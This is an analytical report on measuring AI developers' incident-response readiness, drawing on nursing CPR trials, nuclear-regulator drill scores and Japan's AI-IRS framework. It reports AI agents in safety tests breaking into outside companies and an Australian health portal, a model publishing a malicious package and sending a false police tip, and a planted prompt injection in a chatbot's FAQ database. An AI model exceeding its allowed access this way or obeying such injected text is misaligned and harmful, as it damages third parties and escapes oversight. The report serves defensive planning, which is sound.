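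An AI developer should identify the systems that all its response teams rely on. If the shutdown command, the logs and the staff chat all run through the same cloud account, isolating that account during an attack could cut off the responders as well as the attacker. Strict controls around model weights could also slow the people trying to protect the weights. Facebook thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. A developer may well agree, but it should know how much its controls would delay recovery.

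Facebook's outage was easier to handle than an AI incident in two ways. Nobody was working against the engineers during those six hours, whereas a thief or an AI agent could use that time to copy files or spread. The outage was also obvious. After a control incident, a developer's services may appear to be working normally, so a team that has practised only restarts could be very good at that final stage and still not know that it needed to start responding.

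### Resuscitation skills and hospital exercises

Medicine has the best evidence on how quickly people lose skills they don't use, because researchers can train hundreds of people on identical manikins and measure how each one performs. Skills fade in other fields too. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles on skill loss and found that people who had gone more than a year without practice performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had after training. A drop that large would take an average performer to about the 8th percentile. Mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy suffered more than physical ones, which is discouraging for AI developers, whose responders mostly read logs and make decisions.

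In 2019 Anderson and colleagues published a randomised trial of how often nurses should practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Over one year, participants trained every month, every three months, every six months or once, using a manikin that gave immediate feedback. The researchers then checked how many met a strict standard for the depth and speed of their chest compressions and for letting the chest rise again.

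| Practice interval | Participants tested | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 26 | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 47 | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 48 | 15% |

The gap between monthly and quarterly practice is much larger than the differences among the other three groups. *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students’ Transfer of Performance*, a study of newborn resuscitation, cites the trial as evidence for brief and frequent training. It also cites a study by van Vonderen and colleagues in which two minutes of practice a day improved how staff in a newborn intensive care unit ventilated babies.

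The monthly result warrants some caution because it comes from only 26 people, and those who keep turning up every month may be keener than those who don't. The monthly group also practised far more in total, so the trial can't separate the effect of shorter gaps from that of extra practice. This hardly matters to an employer choosing how often to hold drills, because shorter gaps always mean more sessions, but it matters more to one deciding whether to spread a fixed number of drills evenly or hold several close together.

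A larger trial, *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020), gave all participants the same amount of practice. It randomly assigned 475 first-year nursing students at ten US schools to four training sessions at daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly intervals. A big AI developer could use the same design by giving 60 on-call engineers four short rollback drills each, at randomly assigned intervals, and then timing all of them in a surprise drill six months after their last session. This would cost very little and would provide better evidence about rollbacks than more studies of nurses would.

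*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of studies on retraining health professionals to resuscitate children, found that monthly or more frequent sessions improved performance in simulations. Less frequent sessions had mixed results, and in some studies skills declined. Sessions lasted from two minutes to three and a half hours, and even two minutes a month had the potential to help. The reviewers caution that frequent sessions can have high dropout rates and that the gains cannot be directly linked to patient outcomes.

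These findings support short partial drills. They are also evidence against any schedule, whether of rotating partial drills or full rehearsals, that has staff practice each function only once a year or less.

Two minutes is enough for some useful practice at an AI developer. At the start of each shift, the duty engineer could log in to the shutdown tool, stop a harmless test agent and confirm that it has stopped. This would practise the skill and also check that nobody has broken the tool since the day before. CPR practice has no real equivalent of that check, because the human body doesn't change from day to day. But CPR is a short routine that hardly varies, so a person can repeat it until it is automatic. Repeating one drill would teach an engineer much less about judging whether a strange log entry is a control incident, because the evidence is different each time.

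Evidence from hospitals also gives reason not to count completed training as readiness. *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, a study of newly qualified nurses, notes that health professionals frequently fall short of the main guidelines' standards for CPR, even though CPR training is mandatory for them.

The trials tested people individually on a single skill. A hospital facing a train crash needs its ambulances, emergency department, operating theatres, blood bank and switchboard to work together, and research on exercising all of these at once is much weaker. In 2004 Edbert Hsu and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of how hospitals train staff for mass-casualty incidents and found only 21 that met their criteria. Several suggested that disaster drills can help train staff, but the studies differed widely in design and in what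 they measured, and the reviewers considered the evidence limited.

A broader 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues was more favourable, but much of the benefit it described was in participants' knowledge and confidence. People usually feel better prepared right after an exercise, but most hospitals have too few disasters to tell whether more patients would survive as a result.

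The strongest evidence in medicine concerns small, frequent practice, partly because it is easy to study. A researcher can recruit 475 students but not 475 hospitals. The weaker evidence on large hospital exercises doesn't mean that they work less well, and the lack of randomised trials isn't a reason for a developer to abandon full rehearsals.

AI developers could produce better evidence than hospitals have. Their systems already record when an alert fired, when someone opened it and when the last agent stopped, so evaluators don't have to rely on how confident people felt afterwards. Developers also have smaller incidents and near-misses far more often than a hospital has a disaster. If several developers timed the same steps in drills and real incidents, they could check within a few years whether teams that did well in drills also did well in real incidents.

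## How readiness is measured and what the measures predict

Some popular measures of readiness don't time the response. When developers do time it, they can compare drills with real incidents only if they start and stop the clock at the same events. With different start and end points, one company might report containing an incident in 15 minutes while another would report more than three hours for the same response.

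### Inputs, performance and outcomes

Input measures count what an organisation has, such as a written plan, a full duty roster or trained engineers. Performance measures record what people and equipment do in a drill or an incident, for example how long they take to stop an agent. Outcome measures record the harm, such as the number of systems an agent broke into or the hours customers went without service.

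A company with no roster is probably not ready, but a company that has every input on the list can still respond badly, as Hugging Face nearly did in July.

An incident's outcome is what matters most to the people harmed, but it depends a lot on luck and on what others do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic discovered this only later, when it reviewed its records, so the fairly small damage is not evidence that Anthropic could have limited it.

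Performance measures come closest to measuring readiness because they record the response itself, but they still have to be compared with a limit. If a thief needs an hour to copy a model's weights, being ready for that theft means being able to cut the connection in less than an hour.

### Where the clock starts and stops

One workable set of definitions for an AI developer would be:

| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
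|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | An agent or attacker first breaks a limit | Someone on duty opens the alert |
| Time to decide | Someone on duty opens the alert | The incident commander orders a specific action |
| Time to contain | The commander gives the order | The last affected agent has stopped and its passwords and keys no longer work |
| Time to roll back | The commander orders the rollback | The earlier model answers all traffic and has passed its checks |
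| Time to notify | Someone on duty opens the alert | A person at the affected organisation who can act on the warning confirms receiving it |
| Time to capacity | The commander decides to surge | The required compute is doing the required work |

Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server at 1:00 in the morning. A monitor records the break-in at 1:20, the paging system alerts the duty engineer at 1:50, and she opens the alert at 2:10. The commander orders a shutdown at 2:40. Most of the agents stop by 2:55 and the last one at 3:40, and engineers cancel the last stolen key at 4:10. A lawyer emails the victim at 9:00, and the victim's head of security replies at 13:00.

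By the definitions in the table, detection took 70 minutes, the decision 30, containment 90, and notification 10 hours and 50 minutes. The company could publish much shorter times without lying. Measured detection time would be 20 minutes if the clock stopped when the monitor recorded the break-in, and measured containment time would be 15 minutes if the clock stopped when most of the agents had stopped. Starting the containment clock at the break-in would instead give 190 minutes.

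The times for detecting, deciding and containing add up to the same 190 minutes because each clock starts when the previous one stops. If a company leaves a gap between two clocks, such as the 20 minutes before the engineer opened the alert, its figures omit that delay and nobody has a reason to shorten it.

US nuclear plants must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of when the control room's instruments show that one exists. If an operator takes ten minutes to look at the right dial, those ten minutes count toward the limit.

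A team can decide quickly and still be wrong. Duty staff who shut down every agent at every alert would score well on decision time but would soon make research impossible. A developer therefore needs to record how often its staff choose the right action as well as how quickly they choose it.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores drills

The NRC combines speed and accuracy in one score. Its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how each plant calculates that score and a second one for staff participation. Both scores cover the previous eight quarters and include real emergencies as well as drills and exercises.

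Drill performance = timely and accurate actions / opportunities to perform them × 100

Participation = key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event / all key emergency staff × 100

The actions are classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending how to protect the public. The scores put a plant in one of three colour bands:

| | Green | White | Yellow |
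|---|---|---|---|
| Drill performance | 90% or more | 70% to just under 90% | Under 70% |
| Participation | 80% or more | 60% to just under 80% | Under 60% |

A plant in the green band corrects its own mistakes under routine inspection. The NRC may oversee a plant in the white band more closely, and it takes specific action on a plant in the yellow band. Other NRC indicators have a red band for unacceptable performance, but those for emergency preparedness do not, because the NRC decided that inspectors should make that judgment.

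The NRC originally wanted separate scores for the three kinds of action. It estimated that a plant with one reactor would have about 60 opportunities a year, only five of them recommendations to protect the public, and decided that these were too few to divide into three scores. The combined score can hide a serious weakness. Over two years, the plant would make about ten recommendations among 120 actions, and it could get all ten wrong, do everything else right and still score 92%, which is green. The NRC argues that all of these actions depend on the same training, procedures and equipment, so a plant that is bad at one will probably be bad at the others.

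The thresholds are less scientific than they look. NRC staff reviewed reports of exercises from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that an action had succeeded if inspectors had recorded no problem with it. They counted 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They then took the square root of that rate, 9.7 percentage points, as its standard deviation, subtracted it from the average and rounded up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. With 120 independent opportunities, the standard deviation would be under two points. An average plant would fail about four times in 120, but the green band allows 12 failures. The NRC had no past data on participation, so experts from the agency and the industry agreed on a threshold, which some inspectors considered too generous.

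A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. A plant with 13 failures in 120 opportunities scores 89%, which puts it in the white band. If it then performs ten more actions correctly, its score rises to 117 out of 130, or 90%, and it returns to green. The NRC considered capping the number of opportunities that count, but decided against it because it wanted plants with falling scores to practise more.

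The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, drafted a different kind of measure in *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023). It counts how many times a plant missed an objective in eight quarters. One miss or none is green, and two or more is yellow. This is simpler, but it penalises plants that test more often. If staff miss 5% of their objectives, a plant that tests 20 objectives can expect one miss and a plant that tests 100 can expect five. An AI developer that judged its teams by a similar count would encourage them to ask for fewer drills.

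The participation score exists because a plant could otherwise get a good drill score by sending the same small, well-rehearsed team to every exercise. A drill counts towards participation only if the plant also includes its results in the performance score. A participation score would also expose the weakness of an annual rollback drill that involves only two of the six engineers on overnight duty. With a different pair each year, four of the six (67%) would have practised after two years, which would put participation in the white band even if every drill had gone perfectly.

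The NRC also rejected several measures that companies like to use. It left out training completed because finishing a course doesn't ensure good performance, and the share of drill objectives met because plants set different numbers of objectives and judge them subjectively. It also left out corrections completed on time because plants had no common standard for "on time".

To check the drill score, the NRC applied it to data from 70 plants and found that it generally identified those whose emergency preparedness was already known to be declining. This is useful evidence that the score agrees with inspectors, but there have been too few serious accidents to find out whether it predicts how a plant would handle one. The NRC could learn a little more by reporting the results of real events, even minor ones, separately and comparing them with the same plant's drill results.

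Plants mostly score themselves, so the reliability of their figures depends on outside checks, and the regulator is now checking less. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that inspections of how plants evaluate their drills will move from every year to every two years. The NRC estimates that its wider reforms will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. It has kept the indicators so far. King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that NRC staff dropped a plan to revise all the indicators at once and decided to review them individually from January 2026. When the NRC (2026) rewrote its emergency-preparedness inspections in July, it announced no change to the drill thresholds.

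An AI developer could collect enough small opportunities to calculate both scores within a year by sending each duty team one realistic alert a month. It would check how the team rated the alert's severity, whom it called and what it proposed to shut down. Six teams would receive 72 alerts a year. The developer should report the three kinds of action separately once it has enough of each, so that perfect phone calls can't offset bad shutdown decisions.

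### Observability and controllability

The nuclear scores measure how well people follow a procedure. *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) instead considers whether an AI system gives responders anything they can use. Its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) is a framework meant to extend ordinary computer security procedures, and it has two criteria.

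Observability is the extent to which staff can monitor, in real time, what a system bases its decisions on, its internal state and the data flowing through it. They need this to detect an incident and find its cause. Controllability is the degree to which they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour, preferably by stopping only the part that has gone wrong. They need this for containment and recovery. The institute combines the criteria into four situations:

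| | Staff can control the system | Staff can't control the system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can observe the system | Ideal: they find the fault and isolate it | Limited control: they see the fault but can't intervene |
| Staff can't observe the system | Limited observation: they can stop the system but don't know which part to stop | Unmanaged: they can do neither |

One of the institute's fictional examples is a customer service chatbot that takes its answers from a database of frequently asked questions. An attacker hides an instruction in the database, and the chatbot starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the unmanaged version, returns overwhelm the warehouse, the model's developer and the company that adapted it both report that everything is normal, and the business using the chatbot has to suspend it entirely. In the ideal version, monitoring detects the change to the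 database, the system switches to a backup copy, and customers keep getting correct answers.

Timing each stage of a response separately helps show why a team was slow. Suppose two companies each take three hours to contain a misbehaving agent, but for reasons that need different fixes. One spends most of that time identifying which of the agent's tools is responsible. The other identifies the tool within minutes but can't disconnect it without stopping every agent in the company.

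AI-IRS is a set of concepts with no scoring scale, so two assessors could easily put the same company in different categories. A developer could turn it into a performance measure by planting ten harmless faults in a test copy of its system. Observability would be the share of faults that staff trace to the right source within an hour, and controllability would be the share of healthy functions that keep running while staff contain the faults. A team that traces seven of the ten faults in time but shuts down the whole system to contain each one would score 70% on observability and zero on controllability.

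Anthropic's break-ins show why the definition needs the words "in real time". The company had kept transcripts of its tests, and its staff found the incidents within two days once they searched them, but the evidence had been there for months. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The AI Safety Institute expects AI to eventually do much of this work. In the future it outlines, an "incident judge" infers the cause of a fault, chooses the smallest part of the system to stop and sends the order. This could cut the time to decide from half an hour to a few seconds. The judge's accuracy would have to be measured separately, preferably using faults planted by people whose plans it can't read.

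### Self-ratings

Asking companies how ready they are is the cheapest method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders, conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey, in which organisations rated their response to AI incidents:

| Rating | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18% |
| Good | 39% | 24% |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 32% |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 21% |

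The share choosing one of the top two ratings fell from 67% to 42%. At least three explanations fit these figures. Companies may have become worse at handling incidents, they may have responded just as well to harder incidents, or they may have learned how difficult a response is and rated themselves more honestly. Among organisations that had AI incidents, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%, so many had gained experience. A company that has just had its third incident may be better prepared than it was a year earlier and still rate itself lower.

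Only 8% of the organisations reported any AI incident in either year, so the ratings come either from a small group with experience of incidents or from a larger group that mostly had none. The survey covers businesses in general, most of which use AI models that someone else trained, and it has no respondents from China, so it is weak evidence about AI developers. The developers' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey have the same basic problem.

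Self-ratings are much more useful when someone checks them. Before a drill, the organisers could ask each team to estimate in writing how long its job will take, then compare the estimate with the actual time afterwards. In the imaginary overnight withdrawal, the lead engineer's estimate left out a broken tool and two hours of checking. After a few drills, the company would know which teams' estimates it can trust for functions it hasn't tested lately.

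### How little a few successes prove

A fairly bad team can pass five drills in a row by luck, which would probably make its managers overconfident. If a team's chance of failing each drill is p, its chance of passing n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. A team that fails 45% of the time has a 0.55^5, or about 5%, chance of passing five in a row.

Statisticians commonly use that 5% as a cut-off. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

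95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

At 95% confidence, five passes in five drills can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, though the team may be excellent. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 passes in a row, or 93 drills in total if it fails one.

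At one drill a quarter, 59 drills would take almost 15 years, by which time the company would have replaced its models, its tools and probably most of the team. Short drills are the only realistic way to run that many. A shutdown drill at the start of every shift, with three shifts a day, would produce 59 results in 20 days, but they would cover only the shutdown tool and the engineers' ability to use it.

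The formula also assumes that the drills are independent. Ten rollbacks under identical conditions are closer to one drill repeated ten times.

When a company runs only a few drills, recording times provides more information than recording passes and failures. With five independent drills, there is a 97% chance that the slowest took longer than the team's median time, because the chance that all five fall in the faster half is only 3% (0.5^5). So if the slowest rollback took 40 minutes, the company can be fairly sure that at least half of its rollbacks will take 40 minutes or less under the same conditions, though it can't promise that nearly all of them will. Times can also show that a team is getting slower, for example from 20 minutes to 35 to 50, even while it passes every drill against a one-hour limit.

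### Delays in real incidents

Real incidents have an advantage over drills as tests of readiness because nobody could prepare for them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed enough about incidents for outsiders to work out some of the companies' delays.

TechRadar compares delays in three AI incidents. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia, and the company took 72 days to notice. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents broke into a government website. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. These delays are not directly comparable because the first ends with detection, the second with notification and the third with public confirmation.

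The delay in the Australian case is the easiest to break down. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on June 18, and that OpenAI discovered this on August 11. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, puts the discovery in mid-August. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible. If the August 11 date is right, OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to detect the break-in and 30 to tell the victim.

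Anthropic's own account of its break-ins at three companies dates the earliest to April. The company started searching its transcripts on July 23, had identified all three incidents by the next day and sent its warnings on July 27. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* dates Google's break-ins to May. Irregular, which ran the tests, said it had informed the AI laboratories in late July. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported the break-ins in September.

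| Incident | Began | Start to developer's discovery | Discovery to warning the victim | Start to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | 8 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | 54 days | 30 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 18 | 72 days | – | 83 days |
| Anthropic, three companies | April (earliest) | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |
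| Google, three companies | May | About 50 to 90 days | – | About 110 to 140 days |

The ranges are there because some companies gave only the month, and a dash means there is no exact date. Anthropic was slow to discover that it had victims but warned them quickly. OpenAI warned Hugging Face within a day of noticing suspicious activity but took a month to warn Australia.

OpenAI said it spent that month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs to check what happened before it alarms a government, but the victim may need to preserve evidence in the meantime. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so after 84 days Australia's investigators might have had less than a week before the relevant records disappeared. OpenAI has since changed its position. Its chief strategy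 officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian politicians that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The 84-day figure is also debatable. OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. The agency passed the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity authority, on September 15. If notification is complete only when the warning reaches people who can investigate a foreign AI agent, it took up to 89 days. Similarly, when Anthropic published its account on July 30, it still hadn't reached one of the three companies it had tried to warn on July 27.

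Most of the time to detection passed before anyone started looking. Anthropic's staff began searching 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, and they found all three incidents within a day of starting. OpenAI found the Australian break-in during a review that followed the same attack. A drill that gave a team some transcripts and timed the search would have missed the weakness, which was that nobody had a routine for searching them. To test that, an organiser would have to plant a fake incident in the records without telling anyone and wait to see whether it was found.

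Victims did little better at detection. The two companies that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. The exception is Hugging Face, which found its intruder before OpenAI called.

These figures leave out undiscovered incidents, which makes average detection times misleading. Suppose a company finds four incidents after two days each, then searches its old records and finds a fifth that is 200 days old. Its average rises from two days to almost 42, even though it has become better at detection. OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, so its published delays may well get longer. Comparisons between developers are fairer if they group incidents by the month they began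 and account for how far back each company has searched, because companies that don't look for old incidents will otherwise tend to have better averages.

### Scores and disasters

COVID-19 provided an unusually large test of a readiness score. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on epidemic preparedness, using public information to answer 140 questions on matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and whether the country exercised those plans. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both later had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th with 54.

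In 2020, Najmul Haider and colleagues found that the scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the disease or with their death rates. That comparison was biased against the index because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and count deaths more completely. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both factors and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States was still an outlier. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* found little connection between preparedness indexes and infection rates, but fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

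The index may be informative on average across nearly 200 countries, but it was badly wrong about the country it ranked first. Most of its questions were about inputs such as laboratories, and a country's leaders can ignore even excellent laboratories. A similar index of AI developers would be even harder to trust because it would cover perhaps a dozen companies, too few for errors to average out, and readers would usually want to know about just one of them.

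Exercises have sometimes predicted trouble more accurately than scores. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent several days planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans, killed about 60,000 people and trapped many residents who had no car. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Officials had not finished the plans from the exercise, partly because money for follow-up meetings had run short, and there were too few buses to get people out. A House of Representatives inquiry concluded that officials had only partly put the lessons into practice. Rescuers used one idea from Pam, taking people by boat to the nearest high ground before moving them to shelters.

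Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated a severe influenza pandemic with about 950 participants. Its report concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with one, and listed 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had fully dealt with only eight of them when COVID-19 arrived. Crimson Contagion, a US exercise that ran from January to August 2019, simulated an outbreak of an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. It exposed confusion over which federal agency was in charge and a shortage of protective equipment, and the country had both problems when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

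All of these large exercises found the right problems but changed too little, so a sceptic could conclude that such exercises are a waste of time. One can fairly reply that the exercises worked and the follow-up failed, since an exercise that identified missing buses is not to blame if nobody then provides them. But an organisation pays for an exercise to become readier, and if it never corrects anything, the money is wasted however good the report was. People also remember these exercises because similar disasters followed, and nobody has counted the exercises that warned of problems which never mattered.

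Tracking corrections answers the sceptic better than argument does. A developer could calculate one more performance measure after each exercise:

Corrections proven = corrections that passed a repeat drill / all corrections due × 100

The completion rate depends on whether it counts corrections that owners mark as finished or corrections that work when tested. Suppose an exercise produces 20 corrections and their owners mark 18 as finished by the deadline. The company repeats the relevant drills and finds that 13 of the 18 work. The rate is 90% by the owners' reports, but the true figure is 65%. This can happen even when owners are honest. Someone who rewrites a contact list usually believes the new numbers are right, and only a test call at night will reveal that one of them is for a desk phone in an office that is empty at that hour.

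A company can improve its score on this measure by setting easy deadlines and writing trivial corrections, the same weakness that led the NRC to reject corrections completed on time as a measure. Someone outside the responsible team should therefore approve the deadlines and mark the few corrections that could decide whether a response succeeds. For Cygnus, which eight of the 22 corrections were completed matters much more than the 36% completion rate.

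Some findings also need more time or money than the people who ran the exercise control. Even a diligent government could hardly have rebuilt its stocks of masks between August 2019 and the following March. An AI developer will also have such findings, for example that it needs a second data centre to restore its service. It can still retest its interim plan, such as which customers it would disconnect first. Most corrections to a response plan for AI incidents are much smaller. Repairing a rollback tool or training a second person to find the regional logs takes days, so lack of time doesn't explain why a developer hasn't retested them after three months.
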